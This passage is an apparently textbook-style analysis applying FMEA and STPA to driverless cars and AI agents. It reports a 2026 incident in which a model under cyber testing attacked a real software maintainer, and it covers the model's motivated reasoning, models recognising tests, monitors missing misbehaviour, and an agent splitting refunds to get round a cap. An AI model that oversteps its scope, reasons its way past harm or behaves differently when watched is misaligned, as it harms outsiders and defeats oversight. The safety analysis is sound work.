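*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a related filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and gives the manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its altitude, airspace and acceleration limits, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

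Those flights tested the filter with a human pilot, but other researchers have tested filters with neural controllers on a smaller scale. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a simulation of the VISTA, in which the filter steered a network-controlled aircraft out of another aircraft's path. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used small drones in place of spacecraft, with a filter that limited their position and speed.

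## Distribution shift and retraining after release

Wind tests like those on the drone describe one trained policy in one simulated forest. A car may stay on the road for ten years or more, while the streets change and its makers replace the detector several times. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a white paper from the US Department of Transportation (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), divides risk work into a design stage and an operation stage, the latter covering hazards that nobody discovered during design. FMEA and STPA belong mostly to the design stage. They remain useful in operation only if analysts record their assumptions about the world so that someone can later check whether they still hold.

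### Shift as an entry in each method

In FMEA, distribution shift is a cause. For the northern town where people wear hooded coats in November, the row might look like this (the ratings are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Report the position of every pedestrian |
| Failure mode | Misses pedestrians in hooded coats |
| Effect | The car does not brake (UCA-1) and hits the person |
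| Cause | Winter clothing differs from the clothing in the training pictures |
| Current control | Weekly comparison of confidence scores with those recorded at release |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 10, 5, 7 |
| RPN | 10 × 5 × 7 = 350 |
| Action | Add winter pictures from northern towns to the training and test sets |

The control is a monitor that checks the cars in use, because a test before release cannot reveal a later change. The detection rating here is the chance that the company notices misses have become more common. A weekly comparison can help only people who meet the cars afterwards, not the first people the detector misses. The monitor can also fail, for example when cars lose their data connection, so it needs its own FMEA row.

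In STPA, shift is a mismatch between a process model and the surroundings, with no feedback to correct it. The braking controller's process model is wrong for a few seconds, when it registers an empty road. The training team's process model can be wrong for years if the team believes that the test set still resembles the streets. The team's control action is to keep a version of the detector in service, and it can do so for too long:

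- UCA-6: The training team keeps the detector in service after changes in the streets have reduced its recall below the target (H-1).

The team's existing feedback does not reveal the problem. Test results stay at 99 per cent because the test set has not changed, and the cars report only the pedestrians they detect. An analyst who looks for the missing feedback will propose much the same monitor as the FMEA team. But the control structure also shows who receives the monitor's output and whether that person can withdraw the detector, which the FMEA worksheet row leaves out.

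### Which changes a monitor can notice

Labelling pictures from the road takes people and time, so a monitor that runs continuously has to work without labels. How well it works depends on what has changed.

Hooded coats change the images a pedestrian detector receives, but a person in a coat is still a pedestrian. A monitor can compare the brightness of the images or the detector's confidence scores with those from the test set. Suppose 2 per cent of boxes scored between 0.3 and 0.5, just below the threshold, at release, and 6 per cent do in November. The monitor can detect this change, but the extra boxes could be people in coats or shadows from a low sun. It can also raise a false alarm, since the first snow alters every image but may leave recall unchanged. If the detector gives a person a score of 0.01, the monitor has almost no evidence that someone was missed.

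**The relation between input and correct answer can change.** Suppose the car estimates a pedestrian's distance from how far below the horizon their feet appear. The camera is 1.3 metres above the road, and a garage leaves it tilted down by one degree after replacing the windscreen. A pedestrian 23 metres away now appears where one 33 metres away used to. At 60 km/h the car therefore starts braking 10 metres late, which leaves 3 metres to spare on a dry road and probably none on a wet one.

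The images look ordinary, so an input monitor is unlikely to detect the error. Comparing the distance estimates with the wheel-speed readings would work better, because while the car travels those 10 metres towards someone standing still, the estimated distance falls by 26 metres.

Using a system can change the conditions it operates in. For example, drivers may watch the road less once they find that the car brakes for pedestrians. If they used to react in time to 90 of every 100 pedestrians the detector missed and now react in time to 70, collisions triple even though the detector is no worse. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze could detect the drop in attention without labelled data.

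The system can also distort its own training data. If the cars send back only pictures in which the detector reported a pedestrian, the new data omit every picture in which it missed all the pedestrians, so the engineers see few of the cases they most need. To correct this, the cars can also send back a random sample of pictures for labelling.

Cars can also record each time the driver brakes hard when the detector has reported nobody. The driver observes the road independently of the detector, so the number of these events can reveal misses that don't show up in the scores. But drivers who have stopped watching the road brake less, so the number may fall while the danger increases.

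### From an assumption to an indicator

To monitor an assumption, a team needs a measurable indicator, a threshold, an owner who has the authority to act, and a response agreed in advance. Take the braking car with a miss rate of 1 per cent by day and 10 per cent at night, and suppose its makers tolerate 2 per cent overall. If s is the share of pedestrians the cars meet after dark, then

(1 − s) × 1% + s × 10% ≤ 2%

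so s can be at most about 11 per cent. The cars can count only the pedestrians they detect, and they miss more of them at night, so a true share of 11 per cent appears as about 10 per cent of detections. The complete entry might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | At most 11 per cent of the pedestrians the cars meet are out after dark |
| Depends on it | Occurrence rating for missed pedestrians |
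| Indicator | Share of detected pedestrians who are out after dark, by region, each week |
| Threshold | 8 per cent for a warning; 10 per cent for action |
| Owner | Head of the safety team |
| Response | At 8 per cent, collect and label more night pictures. At 10 per cent, switch to a lower, already tested confidence threshold after dark within a week, and rate the row again |

The response has to be faster than the change, but collecting pictures and retraining can take months, while evenings grow dark within weeks. Switching off automatic braking after dark would be quick, but a function that detects nine out of ten pedestrians is better than none, unless drivers have come to depend on it. The lower confidence threshold increases needless braking (H-2), so the team has to test it beforehand.

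This indicator covers only the mix of day and night. If people start wearing darker coats, the miss rate at night may rise to 15 per cent while the night share stays at 8 per cent. The team therefore needs a second indicator for the miss rate, such as how often drivers brake hard when the detector has reported nobody.

Companies that run driverless cars can also restrict where and when the cars drive. In a 2026 recall over flooded roads, the robotaxi company Waymo tightened the weather limits on its cars and updated their maps while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

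### Systems that adapt by themselves

A car that changes its own confidence threshold at dusk is a simple self-adaptive system. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extend STPA to such systems. They separate the managed system, which does the work, from the managing system, which changes how the managed system behaves.

The managing system runs a loop in which a monitor collects data, an analyser works out the options, a planner chooses one, and an executor applies it. All four use a common store of knowledge about the system, its surroundings and its goals, which Diemert and Weber treat as a shared process model. Earlier hazard analyses of self-adaptive systems mostly assumed that the managing system would work correctly.

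The extension adds a step after the control structure, in which analysts classify each adaptation. The type determines what they must check. The examples in this table apply the types to the braking car:

| Type | Definition | Example | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not affect safety-critical functions | Changing how often the car uploads reports | Can taking measurements disrupt the car, for instance by using too much processor time? |
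| I | Chooses from a fixed set of options that are safe in all conditions | Switching between two detectors that both meet the target day and night | Can the car apply an option outside the approved set? |
| II | Chooses from a fixed set of options that are safe only in stated conditions | Lowering the confidence threshold after dark | Can information about the conditions be late, wrong or missing? |
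| III | The options are not fixed, or nobody can show in advance that they are safe | A detector that keeps training in the car | The Type II checks; can the fail-safe action come late or not at all, or can goals conflict? |

The Type II checks would lead an analyst to consider a light sensor that is slow to register dusk. The car would keep its daytime threshold of 0.5 and so ignore a pedestrian who scores 0.4. Diemert and Weber describe a similar problem in a water heater. The monitor records a change in the incoming flow late, so the heater chooses controller settings for the old flow, and the water may get too hot.

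Their other two examples show that a system can detect a change and still respond badly. In an underwater vehicle, the managing system detects that a sensor has slowed down. But its stored model of how accuracy depends on speed is wrong, so it chooses too high a speed and the vehicle records inaccurate measurements. In a wireless network that reports security incidents, interference blocks some of the transmitters. The planner cannot find a configuration that satisfies conflicting goals, so it changes nothing and the security staff never hear of an incident. The braking car's makers could create the same conflict by requiring automatic braking to be available at all times while forbidding it when recall falls below a certain level.

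Diemert and Weber identified 8 unsafe control actions for the heater, 29 for the network and 45 for the underwater vehicle. They did not compare these results with ordinary STPA, so the counts show that analysts can apply the extension but not that it finds more hazards. The checks are still worth adding, because an analyst could easily overlook the program that changes the settings.

If a company's software retrained the detector and sent each new version to the cars automatically, the adaptation would be Type III, because nobody can list the possible weights in advance. If engineers test and approve each version, retraining is better treated as a design change.

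### What lapses after retraining

After a design change, a team has to decide which parts of its analysis still apply. Retraining changes the detector's weights, so entries that depend on those weights lapse. Entries about the rest of the car, the road or the organisation usually survive:

| Entry | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Losses, hazards, UCA-1 to UCA-4 and their constraints | Survive |
| Worn brushes in the brake actuator | Survives |
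| Dangerous pattern of 23 consecutive misses | Survives if the car, controller and picture rate stay the same |
| No feedback from the cars about missed pedestrians | Survives until the company adds the feedback |
| Miss rates, and occurrence ratings based on them | Lapse |
| Share of misses that a second detector also makes | Lapses, even if the second detector has not changed |
| Confidence threshold of 0.5 | Lapses, because the new network may score the same pictures differently |
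| Normal range of scores used by a monitor | Lapses |
| Loss scenario in which the detector relies on painted stripes | Lapses as a finding but remains a useful test |
| Picture request with no minimum for night | Needs a new check if the team has sent a new request |

The old miss rates no longer apply even if overall recall improves, because the new detector may miss children whom the old one found. Engineers therefore need to compare the two versions person by person and look at what the new misses have in common.

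Entries about the rest of the car can also lapse if retraining comes with other changes. For example, a larger network might process 15 pictures a second instead of 30. The car would still have the same time to spare, but 12 consecutive misses, instead of 23, would use it up. The team would have to recalculate the dangerous pattern and check the limit on late braking in UCA-3.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

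Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes before and after a software update meant to prevent this. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. A company committee restricted freeway driving after each group of events, and Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles.

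The company began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. It intended the update to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV cited repeated entries into active construction zones, including by three cars into one closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. It also cited a car that appeared to try to get round a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic.

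For an STPA of the closed lanes, the hazard could be that a car is in a lane closed for construction, where it may hit workers or equipment. There are at least two unsafe control actions, one by the car's software and one by the company:

- UCA-W1: The automated driving system steers the car into a freeway lane when signs or cones have closed that lane.
- UCA-W2: Waymo permits driverless freeway driving when its software still enters closed lanes.

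The candidate loss scenarios have very different support:

| Loss scenario | Support in the June recall |
|---|---|
| The software does not recognise the closure | Waymo states this for the April events and gives it as a possible explanation for May |
| The software gives too much priority to avoiding another hazard | Waymo gives this as a possible explanation for May |
| The car has no information about a planned closure | Not stated as a cause, but the remedy included better identification of planned closures |
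| Remote staff cannot help a car that has entered a closure | Not stated as a cause, but the remedy allowed more remote assistance |
| The training data contain too few closures of this kind | Not stated |
| Tests of the update leave out the conditions in which the autumn events occurred | Not covered, because these events came later |

Waymo joins its two explanations for May with "and/or", so either or both may apply. The explanations call for different remedies. More training images of cones would help software that fails to recognise a closure, but not software that recognises it and enters anyway. The form's cause field is blank in both the version NHTSA received on 17 June and the amended version of 2 July, so distribution shift is a reasonable but unconfirmed explanation.

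The public explanations for the autumn events are even less specific. The DMV's statement describes what the cars did but doesn't explain why. Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November and attributed the entries to unusual circumstances, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It reported no collisions or injuries. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports that at the end of November Waymo was still working on a remedy and had stopped freeway trips in the meantime.

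UCA-W2 concerns the decision to resume and continue freeway driving. Its process model is that the update works, and entries into closed lanes are the obvious feedback on whether it does. With a threshold of one entry after the update, the first event in October would have led to a new restriction. That may be too strict for a fleet that passes thousands of closures correctly, but in the June recall Waymo gives neither a threshold nor the number of closures its cars passed. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the update reduced the rate of entries.

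In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In STPA terms, the software stopped holding the brakes too soon. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now examining whether the update meant to fix this behaviour failed, because most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

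The DMV will lift the freeway ban once Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Showing that its cars enter fewer than 1 per cent of closures would take about 300 closures without an entry, as with the drone's test flights. The closures would have to be separate, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones. KQED reports that the order also bars Waymo from testing on California's freeways, so the evidence would have to come from simulations, closed courses or other states.

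## Hazard analysis of language models and AI agents

Waymo's software only drives the car, so entering a closed lane is clearly a failure. A language model is harder to judge because the same model may explain a refund policy to one person and write software for another. It is a neural network that learns from a vast amount of writing how to continue a text. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and complete tasks.

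An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a goal and tools, such as email, a database or a web browser. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent splits a person's goal into smaller tasks, uses tools to carry them out, observes the results and revises its plan, while people check on it far less often than it acts.

Suppose an airline uses an agent for customer service. The agent can read the airline's policies, look up bookings, change flights, issue refunds and send emails. All figures in this example are invented.

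### Open-ended functions, actions and aims

An FMEA team would start with the agent's function. "Help customers with their bookings" describes it accurately but doesn't specify whether the agent should refund someone who missed a flight because of a funeral. The airline's rules cover many such cases, but customers will keep bringing new ones. Syed and colleagues list this open-endedness among five features that set agents apart from earlier systems. The others are long sequences of steps in which errors compound, access to outside systems, long gaps between human checks, and interaction with other agents.

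The agent's actions are open-ended too. The braking controller has only one command that matters for safety, while the airline's agent has five tools, which it could use in about 95 trillion (5²⁰) different sequences over 20 steps, not counting variations in refund amounts and email text.

An agent may also pursue an aim that nobody specified. Suppose the developers train the airline's agent by rewarding it whenever a simulated customer leaves satisfied. Every simulated customer who asks for a refund is entitled to one, so paying always earns the reward. Some real customers ask for refunds they are not owed, and the agent pays those too. Syed and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent pursues a stand-in goal that matched the intended one in training but diverges from it in use. Their example is an agent that sends spam to maximise "email responses".

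The detector that relied on painted stripes also learned the wrong thing, but it only misses people where there are no stripes. An agent with the wrong goal can use all its tools to reach it, including to get around safeguards. If the airline caps refunds at £200, the agent may pay £150 twice. This undermines FMEA's list of existing controls, which relies on controls not changing how the part fails. That is true of brushes, which wear at the same rate whether or not an engineer has planned an endurance test.

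### AI-FMEA

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose AI-FMEA, an adaptation of FMEA that sorts failures into four levels. At Level 1, a component fails, such as the model or the documents it draws on. At Level 2, the agent's loop goes wrong, for example when it skips a check or retries endlessly. At Level 3, the agent exceeds a limit on what it may do. At Level 4, the fault lies in a network of agents or in how people govern it. A serious incident can involve all four levels.

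AI-FMEA lists 12 failure modes. Six of them, shortened, are:

| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution or concept drift | 1 | New users, sensors or policies | Errors on fixed test cases | Monitor for drift; test again |
| Unsound reasoning | 1–2 | Invented premises; omitted constraints | Contradictions between repeated runs | Check the reasoning before acting |
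| Outdated or poisoned memory | 2 | No rule for removing old entries | Reuse of outdated facts | Let entries expire; filter new ones |
| Unsafe action | 2–3 | Ambiguous procedure; excess permissions; mistaken target | Attempt at a destructive command | Fewest possible permissions; confirmation; a way to undo |
| Information loss between agents | 4 | Repeated summarising | Missing critical facts | Structured messages; fewer handovers |
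| Escape from a test environment | 3–4 | Reduced safeguards; unintended network access | Traffic across the boundary | List of permitted destinations; automatic isolation |

A team would have to make these rows specific. Suppose a customer with two bookings writes "cancel my old flight", and the agent cancels the one she booked first, which she still needs. The failure mode is an unsafe action, and the cause is a mistaken target. A useful control would show her the flight's date and destination and ask her to confirm before the agent cancels it.

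Pan and colleagues count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure, and an agent that stops and asks a person for help as a success. Counting invalid reasoning as a failure is sensible for an agent that repeats its reasoning. If it grants a justified refund by citing a policy it made up, it may cite the same policy for the next customer, who is owed nothing. However, this definition is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

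The table has two weaknesses as an FMEA. It mixes failure modes with causes. Drift, for instance, is a cause of wrong answers, as in the worksheet row on hooded coats. The table also has no ratings, so a team can't use it to decide what to fix first. Syed and colleagues rate 12 example failures for severity, but all are rated critical or high, and they describe the ratings as illustrative.

For safety, Pan and colleagues suggest a simple measure of risk:

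risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

They warn that most violations by agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, which makes the average cost hard to estimate. Suppose 99 of every 100 violations by the airline's agent cost £10 and the other costs £100,000. The true average is about £1,010. A team that has recorded 50 violations has a 60 per cent chance of having seen no £100,000 violation, in which case it would estimate the average at £10.

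### Ranking failures in a running agent

Most teams use FMEA before release. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) instead uses it to sort the failures that monitors find while an agent runs. The paper rates each failure's severity, probability and exposure, which is how much of the system the failure affects and for how long. It leaves out the detection rating, which makes sense because a monitor has already caught every failure on the list, but the ranking therefore omits failures that no monitor has caught.

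The severity level determines the response:

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Stop automated processing and alert people at once |
| L2, critical | Materially wrong results or missed findings | A person reviews the result before anyone relies on it |
| L3, marginal | Degraded but usable results | People check samples from time to time |
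| L4, negligible | Little effect | Handle automatically or postpone |

Boston and colleagues tried the scheme on an early-stage system for auditors that looks for debts and recent events missing from a company's accounts. They made up 120 sets of documents, planted errors in some of them, and ran the system 220 times. The scheme sent 10,210 marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people, so people had to read one finding in 43.

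However, the monitors could not tell documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's stages fitted together hid the difference. The factor of 43 therefore measures how much reading the scheme saves, but it is not evidence that a wrong audit result would reach a person. Boston and colleagues reasonably conclude that teams should repair such defects before trying to detect errors in individual tasks.

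Even in a finished system, some of the monitors would miss an error that the agent repeats throughout a run, because they flag documents whose scores lie more than two standard deviations from the run's average. They may flag an invoice if the agent misreads the decimal point in that one alone, but not if it makes the same mistake in every invoice.

### STPA of a chatbot and a tool-using agent

STPA starts from losses, so it does not need a complete list of what a model can do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a legal case that Pan and colleagues cite, an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. They class this mainly as a component failure. For a chatbot of this kind, an STPA team might write:

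- UCA-A1: The chatbot tells a customer that she can claim a reduced fare after travelling when the airline's policy rules this out.

The loss is money, for the customer or the airline. The model may have invented the rule, but the team would also consider outdated or contradictory policy pages and the lack of an easy way for the customer to check the answer. It would also notice that the airline's staff don't find out what the chatbot has promised until someone complains, and that a better model would not fix this lack of feedback.

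Once the software can change bookings itself, its commands become control actions in the ordinary sense. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* examines a system in which language models call other programs, using a checklist of six ways for a control action to go wrong. It applies the checklist to the data scientists who modify the models, but the same six prompts work for the agent's own actions. For "change flight", they might give:

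| Prompt | Unsafe control action by the airline's agent |
|---|---|
| Absent | Does not rebook a passenger whose flight the airline has cancelled |
| Incorrect | Rebooks another passenger with the same name |
| Mistimed | Rebooks after the last seat has gone |
| Wrong sequence | Cancels the old seat before securing a new one |
| Prolonged | Keeps rebooking as fares change, with a fee each time |
| Stopped early | Changes the first flight but not the connection |

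These entries apply whichever of the 95 trillion sequences the agent follows. Any sequence that cancels the old seat too soon breaks the same constraint. A few lines of ordinary software can enforce that constraint by refusing the cancellation until a new booking exists. Pan and colleagues recommend this kind of check outside the agent. They say a company should describe an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's but restrict its access as if it were an untrusted account.

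Listing a tool's possible effects in advance works well when the tool has a narrow purpose. A web browser or a command line can affect almost anything, so the team cannot make such a list and instead has to state what the agent may do and block everything else.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out hazard analysis. The model is one of five controllers, along with the software that validates the model's output, a voting mechanism, the gate that reports pass through before release, and the on-call engineer. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, a report released with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The paper attributes these hazards to the tool around the model, so replacing the model would not remove them.

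Analysts can inspect part of an agent's process model, because much of it is text. The language model works from its context window, a limited amount of text containing its instructions, the conversation and the results from its tools. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists 15 failure modes, including the loss of earlier text when the window fills up. The system then behaves as though the lost instructions had never existed, and no error message appears. For example, an agent may cancel a customer's return flight because her message saying she must keep it, written an hour earlier, is no longer in the window. An analyst can find this cause by reading what was left in the window, which is much easier than finding it in a network's weights.

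### Failures between agents

Companies increasingly let several agents work together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six failure modes that can arise even when one organisation runs all the agents. Each comes with a hypothetical example:

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading failure | A forecasting agent reads 10.5K units as 105K, and other agents buy materials, book overtime and hire trucks |
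| Poor communication | Two agents understand the word "stable" differently |
| Monoculture | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same scheme |
| Conformity | A panel of agents adopts the first plan that one of them proposes |
| Poor model of other agents | A pricing agent and an inventory agent respond to the same forecast without coordinating |
| Mixed motives | One agent orders more stock while another delays orders to save cash |

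Suppose an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. Demand surges and the substation fails again. An FMEA worksheet with rows for each agent might show no failure, because each agent used the word as its own field does. In STPA, the announcement is an unsafe control action because the agent issues it while the substation cannot carry a full load. The remedy is for the grid agent to report the permitted load in megawatts instead of describing the substation as "stable".

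In the pricing example, two actions that are each reasonable combine to leave a shop with unsold stock. Suppose the shop sells 100 games consoles a week at £100, and a forecast predicts that demand will rise by 300 per cent. The inventory agent orders 400 consoles. The pricing agent raises the price by 250 per cent, to £350, and only 60 people buy one at that price, so 340 are left over. A control diagram would show two controllers acting on the same sales with no link between them. Always setting the price first, then forecasting demand at that price, and only then ordering stock would avoid this problem.

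Agents in a monoculture can share the same weaknesses, just as two pedestrian detectors can both miss people in dark clothing. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents without evidence that they fail independently.

Reid and colleagues cover how such failures arise and how a team can estimate their likelihood. They leave each organisation to assess severity because it depends on how the system is used. An FMEA team can use the six failure modes as starting points, but still has to trace each one to a loss.

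### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the test ran with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

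An STPA would include at least two unsafe control actions:

- UCA-T1: The agent submits malicious code to a software project when the project is not part of the test.
- UCA-T2: The institute gives the agent internet access when the network does not confine it to the test's targets.

UCA-T2 has a clear remedy, which is to stop enabling internet access by default, and AISI has done this. UCA-T1 needs a causal explanation. During the run, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This suggests that its process model was wrong and that it attacked because it mistook a real person for a simulated one.

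Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer.

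The added facts changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four of the facts, most of its answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in 3 of 25 runs.

STPA's distinction between a process model and a decision rule helps explain these results, although Järviniemi and colleagues do not use STPA themselves. Correcting the process model did not stop the attacks, so the more likely cause is the decision rule, which apparently gave too little weight to harming outsiders compared with finishing the task. The rule responded to an explicit ban, but not reliably. With the ban in place there were 3 attacks in 25 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 28 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.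 A ban also covers only the actions that someone has thought to forbid.

The distinction is harder to draw than it is for a braking controller, because a correct answer to a direct question does not prove that the same information guided the model while it worked. During the task, the model often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, and gave poor reasons. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers to their questions, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning".

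The decision rule may therefore have distorted the process model. An analyst could record this as a loss scenario in which the agent receives correct information but interprets it in whatever way lets the task continue. Giving the agent more facts would then be a weak remedy. In many of the runs where the model continued the attack, its reasoning did not mention harm to real people.

### Training that rewards finishing

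Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model complete its task. They had no details of the training and call their evidence indirect.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point in training for finishing a task and nothing otherwise, and in some tasks the only quick route crosses a boundary. In some attempts the agent writes "this is only a simulation", crosses the boundary and earns the point, while in others it stops to ask for permission and earns nothing. Training makes both the sentence and the action more likely. Everything in training is simulated, so the sentence is true there and the agent is never penalized for a false claim. When the agent later works on the real internet, the sentence is false, but the agent still tends to write it and cross the boundary. The reward-signal step of ML FMEA is the natural place to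 record this cause.

Two results from Järviniemi and colleagues fit this account. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable models from Anthropic, so a lack of ability does not explain these arguments. As it got further into the task, it also answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Neither result proves that training was the cause, which would take experiments by researchers with access to the training process.

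### Detection ratings when a model can recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The last column gives the main reason in the model's written reasoning when it did not go through with an attack:

| Model | Maker | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
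|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
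| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 do not justify an FMEA occurrence rating of 1. Obstacles mostly held GPT-5.5 back, and these may be absent in other settings. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

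If a model can recognise tests, the detection rating for a failure can change greatly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks of some kind, and a company tests it 300 times. If the model behaves in the tests as it does in use, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is about 1 in 5 million. The medical scale described earlier rates the probability that a failure goes unnoticed, and this probability gets a 1, the best rating. If the model instead recognises 270 of the 300 tests and behaves well in those, only the other 30 are informative. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour rises to 21 per cent, and the rating becomes 10.

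A team therefore needs to estimate how often the model recognises its tests, which is hard to do. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2 per cent of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified such a test in 45 per cent of its answers. The reasoning may have left out what the model could recognise, or the question may have prompted the idea. Until a team can narrow that range, it should give pre-release tests a poor detection rating for this kind of failure.

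Monitoring a model in use can also miss failures. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that compares each action's target with a list of permitted targets does not depend on that reasoning.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may overstate what it would do to real people. But the team should not dismiss such results, because models sometimes write that they are in a simulation during real work. They did so in 0.76 per cent of the internal use that OpenAI examined. At that rate, a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would have 7,600 tasks a day in which an agent might treat real people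 as part of an exercise.

Because both detection ratings are so poor, the actions in the worksheet should focus on limiting what the agent can reach. A network that connects only to the test's own machines protects outsiders whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

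## What safety standards ask for

Customers, assessors and regulators expect a company that makes braking systems or insulin pumps to follow safety standards when it looks for hazards. Committees of engineers write these standards for each industry. Several committees have recently added documents on learned components in cars, industrial machinery and medical devices, but they offer much less guidance to the makers of AI agents.

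All of these documents are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. An international standard usually contains requirements that a company has to meet to claim conformity. A publicly available specification (PAS) or technical specification (TS) can also contain requirements, but standards bodies publish these when the need is urgent or the subject is still developing. A technical report (TR) only gives information.

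### Cars

ISO 21448, the standard that defines functional insufficiencies, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. Schmitt and colleagues point out that it extends to training, where makers have to identify insufficiencies in the specification and measurement data used for machine learning. Annex D describes an analysis of offline training, which takes place outside the car, before release. For the braking car, that analysis should cover the request for pictures, which set no minimum for night.

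Makers also have to judge the risk that remains. Under ISO 21448, the maker chooses an acceptance criterion, for example that the function is at least as safe as a competent human driver, and turns it into testable targets for each type of scenario (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*).

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adds provisions for the AI parts of a car. Engineers use it with ISO 26262, and also with ISO 21448 if the system has complex sensors. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) combines ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 for a model that estimates a battery's charge. The makers of the braking car would need all three standards because it has a camera.

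Under ISO/PAS 8800, makers derive safety requirements for the AI system partly from those for the whole car, and then derive data set requirements from them. For the braking car, the chain might look like this (the figures are invented):

- **Car:** brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path less than 2 seconds ahead (C-1).
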